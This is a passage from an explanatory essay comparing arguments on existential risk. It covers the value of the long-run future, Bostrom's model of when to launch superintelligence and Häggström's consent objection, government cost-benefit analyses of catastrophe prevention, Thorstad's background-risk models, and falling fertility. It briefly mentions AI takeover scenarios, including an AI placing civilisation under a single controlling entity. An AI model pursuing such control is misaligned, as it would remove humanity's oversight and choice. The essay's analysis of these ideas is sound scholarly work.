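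The model leaves out anything that happens before 2100, including the deaths of billions of people, on the longtermist assumption that nearly all value lies later. It also doesn't specify a population axiology, although the choice could change *F* completely. "Surviving" covers any course of events that hasn't practically guaranteed a future of near-zero value, so an outcome in which every human dies can still count as survival if another species might build a civilisation. MacAskill admits that some AI takeovers therefore count as failures to survive, while others count as survival with a lower *F*.

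If aliens are likely, *F* should be lower than it first seems. They would have made some use of the resources we take, so we have to subtract what they would have achieved from our contribution. For instance, subtracting 2.5 from both an expected future of 10 and a best feasible future of 100 reduces *F* from 10% to 7.7%. An AI that fills space with worthless objects can then score far below zero, because it takes resources that aliens would have put to good use. MacAskill thinks preventing such a takeover should still count as work on survival, so he suggests measuring value from a baseline in which such an AI has taken over, rather than one in which life from Earth has disappeared.

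A more serious difficulty, which MacAskill takes from the economist Philip Trammell, is that *S* and *F* may be connected. A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways, so the futures we save may be worse than average. In his example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, since 38 out of every 40 catastrophes would happen there. The expected value of *F* is then 1.9%. Removing all the risk would add 0.0038 to the value of the future, rather than 0.02.

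MacAskill mentions a possible connection in the other direction. We don't know how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If it can do a great deal, an AI takeover is more likely, but the future could also contain more value, so a takeover may be most likely in the cases where preventing it matters most. He finds this less convincing, though he calls the matter debatable.

### Is the future good in expectation?

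The model also assumes that *F* is above zero. If the future after survival is bad in expectation, raising *S* makes things worse.

One way to predict the value of the future is to extrapolate from the present. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most human lives are worth living and will probably get better. They say that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and they think those lives are probably not worth living. The lives of wild animals are harder to judge. Wild vertebrates outnumber humans by about 10,000 to one, and insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one. Many of these animals die painful deaths soon after birth.

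Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model of what would happen if a civilisation like ours spread through space, taking animals with it. The result was positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with 10,000 times fewer neurons than a human counts for a ten-thousandth as much under the first method and a hundredth as much under the second. We have no good way to decide between these weightings, so we can't determine by extrapolation even whether the future is better than nothing.

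Their main argument for optimism is more abstract. Future people will have powerful technology, and some of them will care about others. They may value the same things we would value after reflection, or things we are indifferent to, but they are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. Far more people want to create happiness than want to create suffering for its own sake. If our descendants use even a small share of their resources to create happy minds, that happiness could outweigh a great deal of accidental harm.

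The weakness of this argument is that indifference can do enormous damage. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, though hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this, and worry that future societies could use vast numbers of digital minds as tools. They reply that people who cared even slightly about such minds would probably design them to have good lives. That seems plausible if doing so costs nothing, but farmers could have improved their animals' lives at a modest cost and mostly didn't.

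Brauner and Grosse-Holz think humanity's survival gains fairly little value from the option of leaving the decision about settling space to wiser descendants, who could stop if it looked harmful. They argue that descendants good enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space decently anyway, and that cruel or indifferent ones wouldn't stop. In their model, where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option added only 0.07.

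Taking everything together, including the chance that something worse would replace us, they conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most consequentialist views, though close to neutral on some. They also count the side benefits of this work, which often makes smaller disasters less likely and encourages countries to cooperate. These could be valuable even to someone unsure whether survival itself is good.

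*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may be significantly or even completely ignorant of whether the long-run future has positive value. It finds that if our ignorance is deep enough, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. This problem affects work on flourishing less. For example, if *S* is 80% and *F* is −10%, removing all the risk would lower the expected value of the future by 0.02, but raising *F* to its maximum would increase it by 0.88.

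## What follows if only people already alive count?

Unless medicine changes a great deal, nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years whether or not humanity survives. A person-affecting view changes both the stakes and the baseline. The loss from extinction is the rest of eight billion lives rather than a billion-year future, and the alternative is a world in which those people die anyway, a few decades later. A technology that might stop people dying of old age could then justify taking a large risk of extinction.

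### What a year of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compares the value of reaching an advanced future sooner with the value of reaching it more safely. He imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10<sup>13</sup> stars that includes our galaxy. With ten billion people around each star, it would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every second of delay means about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> fewer lives, which fits his figure of "over 10<sup>13</sup>". For minds run on computers, he puts the loss at 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second. His inputs give closer to 3 × 10<sup>28</sup>, but this difference does not affect his argument.

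On the total view, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. This calculation assumes that every year of the settled future is equally valuable and that waiting doesn't itself add risk.

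On a person-affecting view, the loss from sudden extinction in 2003 would have been an average of 40 years of life for each of six billion people. Bostrom considers this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outrank everything else. That changes if some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe. He thinks it would be rash to put the chance of this below 1%, and a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth far more than 40 ordinary years, unless extra years and resources quickly lose their value. Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen use the name "prudential longtermism" for the related idea that our acts may affect people alive today mainly through what happens to them in the far future.

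People alive today can benefit from this future only if they live to see it, so speed matters as well as safety. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation. If everyone who survives until the new technology arrives would gain an extremely long life, the one-point cut is worth a delay of about 15 months, compared with 10 million years on the total view.

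### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die of something else. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development have used.

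His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is around 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful launch would let medicine keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

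(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

Few people think the choice is between now and never. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, it may be better to wait, although some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at *p* and shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. He writes *m*<sub>0</sub> for the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> for the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is then

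(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the best wait, in years, for some values of the starting risk and the speed of safety progress.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
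| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 |

The best wait is often longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, too many people die during the wait to justify the small improvement. If it halves every year, a wait of a few years is enough.

These waits are probably too short, even for someone who accepts the moral premise. The formula uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, because that gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the population a year, since much of the world is young and will die decades from now. Fewer people would therefore die early in the wait than the formula implies. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is 8.6 years instead of eight months.

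### Patience, quality and who goes first

The 97% threshold also assumes that a year of life in the distant future matters as much to people as a year of life now. Bostrom tries discounting future years by 3% for each year people must wait for them. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

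If life after a successful launch would be twice as good, the threshold rises again, to 72%, and in the same case it becomes best to launch at once. But however good the new life would be, if the risk is falling by 10% a year, it is best to launch immediately only when the risk is below about 34%. Above that, another year of safety work improves people's chance of reaching the new life by enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. When the gain in quality is large, discounting can also have the opposite effect and favor launching sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

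Most people value each extra year of life less than the one before, which these calculations don't account for. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom adjusts for this using a middle estimate, from health economics research, of how quickly the value of extra years declines. With discounting and better quality of life still included, the threshold falls from 72% to 61%, and the best waits get longer.

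Giving priority to the worse off generally favours launching earlier. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and may not live long enough to benefit from a safer launch later. Bostrom considers the objection that people have had a full life by about seventy, so dying at eighty is no great misfortune. This would give the young a stronger claim to be kept safe and make the best launch date much later. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remedy. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

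He suggests reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely. Safety researchers would probably progress fastest once they could study the actual system, so a delay of a few months or years at that point could be worth more than the same delay earlier. He would accept a much longer wait if medicine improved without superintelligence. For example, if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death for them than waiting ten years does now.

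### Who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could drive development into secret military programmes or turn a short pause into a permanent ban. He also leaves future generations for later work. In reply to critics online, he has said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view.

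The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this restriction a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste without taking responsibility for it. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and here the patient is everyone on Earth. Häggström admits that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a launch should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of humanity. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

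Bostrom could reply that this refusal is a mistake, since the same people accept some risk of death whenever they drive. But people can be wrong about their own lives and still have the right to decide. The calculation measures how much they would gain, not whether anyone may take the gamble for them.

The simple inequality also ignores how years of life are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of people who die at launch, instead of the chance that everybody does. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 96% of humanity, while the other 4% go on to live for 1,400 years. The inequality counts this as an improvement because average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but it is hard to see such a launch as comparable to surgery. The model also assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life, though some people might never be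 able to afford it.

People also care about more than how long they live. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and thinks younger people who would hurry for the sake of their grandparents roughly balance them. But he considers only relatives who already exist. Häggström also cares about future generations, and the surveys described earlier suggest that many other people want humanity to continue. These are wishes of people alive today, so even someone who gives no weight to future people for their own sake has some reason to consider those wishes.

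Even a modest wish to benefit future generations can justify a much longer wait. One reader of the paper suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, as before, the best selfish choice is to wait eight months and launch with a 19% risk. Accepting a 10% shorter life expectancy allows a wait of nearly 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%.

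### What would it be worth paying to prevent a catastrophe?

Counting only living people can also support much more caution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the same cost-benefit methods that the US government applies to road safety. They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

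They propose a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For the United States the calculation runs as follows:

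1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. The government's lowest value for a life is $7 million. It bases such values on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, for instance, they would together pay $7 million to save one life in expectation.
3. The lives saved are therefore worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.
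4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The package therefore passes the test even if nobody born later counts. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the least certain figure. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the package would only have to prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand worlds like ours, which they consider a low bar. The benefits to living Americans would still cover the cost if the reduction were only 0.08 points, about a twenty-fifth of the decade's risk. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the government's main value for a life, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

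One argument for the proposed pandemic measures relies less on guesses about unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Reducing the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base policy on the value of future lives, because the argument for doing so "overshoots". If losing future generations is an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this. They might accept a policy that mostly benefits themselves, and Shulman and Thornley think such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one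 based on future lives.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much people should spend in total, rather than whether one package is worth its price. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity and the mortality risk was about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

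Whether it makes sense to pay that much depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, in a single event at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to about 0.67%.

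If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. When Jones varies his assumptions at random, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%, the average is above 8%, and in most cases people should spend at least 1%. They should spend nothing in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of US GDP a year. Jones, Shulman and Thornley are all guessing how much safety money can buy, but Jones's results suggest that only a very pessimistic guess would justify spending almost nothing.

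### Why the advice differs

Bostrom, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley all argue from the interests of people alive today. Yet Bostrom finds that accepting a large risk of extinction may be worthwhile, while the others would spend a great deal to reduce a small one. They differ mainly because they weigh the risk against different losses. In Bostrom's model, people who avoid the risk by never launching superintelligence give up about 1,360 years of life each. In the other models, people who reduce the risk give up some ordinary consumption, which in a rich country is a small loss compared with losing one's life.

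So the two kinds of advice are compatible. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 more years, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy. For someone with only 40 years left, the same cut adds less than five months. Bostrom's assumptions therefore make spending money on safety even more valuable, but they count against waiting a long time to gain safety, because people die while they wait.

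In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones was surprised to find that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

The utility function in Jones's 2025 paper helps to explain this. Valuing a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, makes each of 40 remaining years worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, ignoring discounting. On his function, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of each year only to 5.5 times present consumption, so wealth alone could never justify a risk of death above 18%. Doubling people's remaining years at their present standard of living could justify a risk of up to 50%. Someone who expects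 AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives should therefore be far more cautious than Bostrom.

### Could a higher risk make people do less about it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people alive today could work less hard to prevent extinction as the danger to them grows, because people who expect the world to end have less reason to invest in the future.

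In their model, each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying individually, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person gives next year's consumption a weight of (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) relative to this year's, since either event would prevent them from enjoying it. Someone who cares about their descendants' consumption as much as their own, in a family whose size stays constant, has no reason to discount for individual deaths, because a child replaces each relative who dies. But extinction would end the whole family, so this person uses a weight of 1 − *M*.

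Suppose this person thinks the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%. A benefit 50 years away is then worth 95% as much as the same benefit today. If they come to believe the risk is 1%, the future benefit is worth only 61% as much. A sea wall or a long research programme then looks like a worse investment, and a programme to prevent extinction might too. Growiec and Prettner suggest this helps explain why humanity invests so little in preventing catastrophes. They make an exception for measures that people believe would work, because approving such a measure would also lower the risk people expect.

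The exception matters because people rarely pay for a safety measure unless they expect it to work. Growiec and Prettner derive how much people discount the future and infer from this how spending on prevention would change. Jones models the spending decision directly and finds that doubling the risk from 0.5% to 1% nearly doubles the best level of spending. In his model the danger comes only once, so people who survive it can expect to live out the rest of their lives. If the same danger returned every year, surviving it once would be worth less.

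## How many future lives does reducing a risk save?

If future people count as well as those already alive, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe depends on how many people would otherwise have lived. Most large estimates multiply the number of people a place could support by the time they could spend there. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) assumes that at least a billion people could live on Earth at a time, and that the planet will stay habitable for another billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Multiplying the number of lives by a cut in risk of 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one-millionth of a percentage point, gives his estimate of a hundred million lives, mentioned earlier.

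Greaves and MacAskill give similar estimates for three places, counting only biological people.

| Place | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |

The figure for Earth assumes that humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. People living throughout the Solar System could use over two billion times as much sunlight as we do now, and the Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. A 0.1% chance of filling the Solar System would produce that figure.

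These calculations assume that humanity fills the available room and survives for the whole period. Thorstad objects to both assumptions, arguing that humanity faces danger again every century, that removing one threat leaves the others, and that people may not have enough children to fill even the Earth.

### A danger that returns

Suppose the chance of extinction in each century, the period risk, is always *r*. The chance of lasting *N* centuries is then (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the cumulative risk, the chance of going extinct within that time, is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If the period risk is 1%, the chance of lasting the ten million centuries in Bostrom's estimate is a decimal that starts with more than 43,000 zeros after the point.

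For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting ten million centuries, the period risk in each century must be below about 1.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or one in 540,000. (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, a small error.) Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is one in six, which is about 90,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous cut in period risk, repeated in every century, but people alive today can influence the next few centuries at most.

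Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations. Suppose we want the risk to average one in a million per century, but our century has a risk of one in ten. About 100,000 later centuries would have to be perfectly safe to make up for ours. Each generation would have to make sacrifices that mostly benefit later ones, and none could punish its successors for failing to do the same.

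All this assumes that later centuries are about as dangerous as ours. If they were perfectly safe, cutting this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> would raise the chance of lasting a billion years by the same amount, and Bostrom's calculation would be correct. So the number of lives we save by reducing risk now depends on how much risk there will be afterwards.

### What is one safer century worth?

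In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad makes this precise with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it, and nothing after extinction has any value. With a constant risk *r*, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. With ten billion lives a century, that is 40 billion expected lives instead of the 10<sup>14</sup> in the table. If *r* is 1%, the value is 99 centuries' worth, or about a trillion lives.

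Suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing the risk in later centuries. For example, *f* is one half if we reduce the risk from 20% to 10%.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
2. Surviving it gives us *v* for this century and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these are worth *v*/*r*.
3. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

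The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. The first reduction is ten times larger, but it saves a future that we expect to be ten times shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

We can also measure the reduction in percentage points. Cutting the risk by an amount *d* is worth *d* × *v*/*r*, so each point is worth less the higher we think the risk is. With Bostrom's billion lives a century and a constant risk of 20%, a cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> is worth 50 lives rather than 100 million. If we instead cut the risk by a given fraction, the value is the same however high the risk is. So in this model, a higher risk never makes reducing it more valuable, although people often argue that existential risk is high to show that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

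Thorstad considers several assumptions that might support the larger estimates, including that later centuries will be better or more populous. If the *n*th century from now is worth *n* times as much as this one, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*/*r*. If it is worth *n*<sup>2</sup> times as much, the reduction is worth *f* × *v*(2 − *r*)/*r*<sup>2</sup>. A 10% reduction of a 20% risk is then worth half a century like ours in the first case and 4.5 centuries in the second. If the risk is 0.02% throughout, the same proportional reduction is worth 500 centuries in the first case and about five million in the second. In these cases, growth can make the stakes astronomical only if the risk is already low.

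Our efforts might also make every later century safer, perhaps through lasting institutions, but this helps less than one might expect. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and there is no growth, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

But a century of human life is worth a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion could reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.001 percentage points. With ten billion lives and a constant 20% risk each century, that reduction saves 500,000 expected lives at $2,000 each, half what it costs to save a life with bed nets. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their estimate, but the calculation shows that reducing existential risk could be a good use of money without being astronomically valuable. Thorstad allows for this possibility.

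### When other threats remain

His main practical example comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, who consider spending $250 billion on measures that would reduce the risk of extinction from disease by 1% of its current level. They assume that extinction would cost 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, which is ten billion people for a million years, and they estimate the risk in three ways:

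- People at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave median estimates of 0.05% for extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100, and 2% for an engineered one.
- Earlier risk assessments imply that research on dangerous pathogens has a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be existential.
- Deaths from wars and terrorist attacks follow a power law, in which disasters become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. They extend this pattern to attacks that kill five billion people, and assume that a tenth of these lead to extinction.

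Even the least favourable estimate gives a cost of $1,600 per year of life, well below the tens of thousands of dollars that many governments will pay. But this calculation leaves out background risk, the existential risk from everything else. If a war or a hostile AI might soon end humanity anyway, preventing an extinction-level pandemic gains much less than a million years.

The table gives the cost in dollars of saving a year of life once we include other risks. It uses the original inputs because Thorstad's version of the survey row contains arithmetic errors that make some costs too low. "Total risk" is the chance of extinction from any cause in each century.

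| Source of the risk estimate | Original | Total risk 20%, every century made safer | Total risk 20%, only this century made safer | Total risk 1%, only this century made safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.13–5 | 50–2,000 | 250–10,000 | 25–500 |
| Pathogen research | 31–1,600 | 12,500–625,000 | 62,500–3.1 million | 3,100–156,000 |
| Power law | 18–50 | 7,100–20,000 | 36,000–100,000 | 1,800–5,000 |

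Thorstad compares these costs with those of good global health programmes, which are about $100 per year of life. If the measures help only this century, almost all the estimates are well above that. Many are still low enough for a government that pays tens of thousands of dollars per year of life, particularly if the total risk is 1%.

He makes two separate corrections because he reads the original proposal as cutting biological risk by 1% in every century. Greaves and MacAskill use the same figures to estimate a reduction over the next hundred years only. On their reading, the only problem is the assumption that the survivors would get a million years, which is how long we would expect humanity to last if the risk were about one in 10,000 per century. So the figures in the original column differ from those in the columns on the right mainly because they assume a different level of risk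 after this century.

### If the danger soon passes

Suppose the risk is *r*<sub>1</sub> this century and *r*<sub>2</sub> in every later one. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* still raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*<sub>1</sub>. But survival is now worth *v*/*r*<sub>2</sub>, because the length of the future depends on the later risk. The gain is therefore

*f* × *r*<sub>1</sub> × *v*/*r*<sub>2</sub>.

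If the two risks are equal, this is *f* × *v*, as before. If the risk is 20% now and one in a million afterwards, a 10% reduction is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 centuries. When the two risks can differ, a higher risk today makes the reduction more valuable.

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The value of reducing risk now depends on both how soon the risk falls and how low. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20% until the danger passes.

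| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same danger every day for a year. If both could expect a long life once the danger passed, the first should spend a lot to stay alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

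The hypothesis has some appeal. The astronomer Carl Sagan, often credited with it, thought that any civilisation that develops science will suddenly gain the means to destroy itself, and will then either learn to control them or perish. On this view, the problem is that our power has grown faster than our wisdom. Ord similarly hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individuals don't change much.

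Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why we should expect so large a change. If countries acted for humanity as a whole, a country with 5% of the world's people would have 20 times as many people to protect and might take existential risk 20 times as seriously. But reducing the risk from 20% to one in a million means dividing it by 200,000. More patient institutions would help too, but voters might reject a government that was much more patient than they were. Since pessimists think the risk is high because of new technology, they also have to explain why even more powerful technology won't make it higher.

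Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more detailed argument in 2020, based on economic growth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they have reason to put more of their labour and research into safety. In his model, risk may rise for some centuries, but under a range of conditions the best use of resources eventually drives it towards zero, fast enough to leave humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

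Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts about it. The first is that consumption creates the danger in the model. That fits climate change, but people who think existential risk is high worry mostly about engineered pathogens and AI, where the danger comes from technology itself. Research on safety can also be dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it, so Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Thorstad's second doubt is whether countries would spend as much as would be optimal in the model, because each would rather leave the cost to others and most of the benefit would go to people who can't yet vote.

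Others expect safety to come from settling space, since a disaster on one planet would leave the others unharmed. This works well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would offer little protection against an AI that had taken control of the Earth or people determined to spread a lethal virus. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat from elsewhere, but humanity won't have such settlements for a very long time.

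Thorstad mentions, but doesn't try to answer, the further argument that an advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. This is an important omission because the change could be fast and large, and wouldn't depend on people gradually becoming wiser or richer. But the same technology is one of the main reasons for thinking this century is dangerous, and a world under permanent control might be safe from extinction while losing most of its value in other ways.

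### Will people fill the available room?

The calculations so far have used a fixed number of lives per century, such as ten billion. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, ask what would happen if people everywhere had as many children as people in rich countries do now. To keep a population stable, women need to have about 2.05 children on average, slightly more than two because more boys than girls are born. Two-thirds of people already live in countries below that level. The average in the United States was 1.66 in 2020, and two of the three main forecasting groups expect the world average to be about the same in 2100. The United Nations expects 1.86.

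At a fertility rate of 1.66, each generation is about 81% as large as the one before. The world had around 140 million births in 2022, which comes to 4.2 billion over a thirty-year generation. If every later generation is 19% smaller, future births total roughly 4.2/0.19 = 22 billion. Geruso and Spears's more careful projection follows the United Nations forecast until 2100 and then assumes fertility settles at 1.66. It gives a little under 30 billion. Since about 120 billion people have been born so far, four-fifths of all human lives would already have begun.

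The result changes little if fertility settles at another low level. Any rate between 1.0 and 1.8 gives about 20 to 30 billion future births. The arithmetic resembles that of extinction risk, because a population that shrinks by 19% every generation has the same expected number of future births as a stable one with a 19% chance of dying out every generation.

If only 25 billion people are still to come, Bostrom's 10<sup>−8</sup> cut in risk saves at most 250 future lives. Extinction would still be a vast loss, since it would prevent about three times as many lives as there are people alive now. But a war or famine that changed the long-run population could matter nearly as much. Thorstad adds that persuading people to have more children might then do far more good than preventing extinction, at least if one rejects the principle of neutrality.

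Geruso and Spears think depopulation is dangerous partly because a world with a few million people would be easier to wipe out and might not be able to sustain modern technology. They don't predict that low fertility will continue until nobody is left. They cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below the replacement level until 2300. No country with low fertility has yet returned to a level that would prevent long-term decline, but the record covers only a few decades, and habits may well change over several centuries.

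The decline might end if groups with many children become a larger share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children often don't share their parents' attitudes to family size, and that the process would take centuries. He is also sceptical that technology will make raising children attractive enough to end the decline. Washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours have made it easier, but people have had fewer children.

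Digital minds might not follow this pattern. If someone designed them to value expansion, they could fill the available space far more reliably than humans would. Thorstad says that anyone who wants to create huge numbers of happy minds might therefore have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of the welfare of human ones. He leaves readers to decide whether this counts for or against that goal.

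### Settling the stars, quickly or slowly

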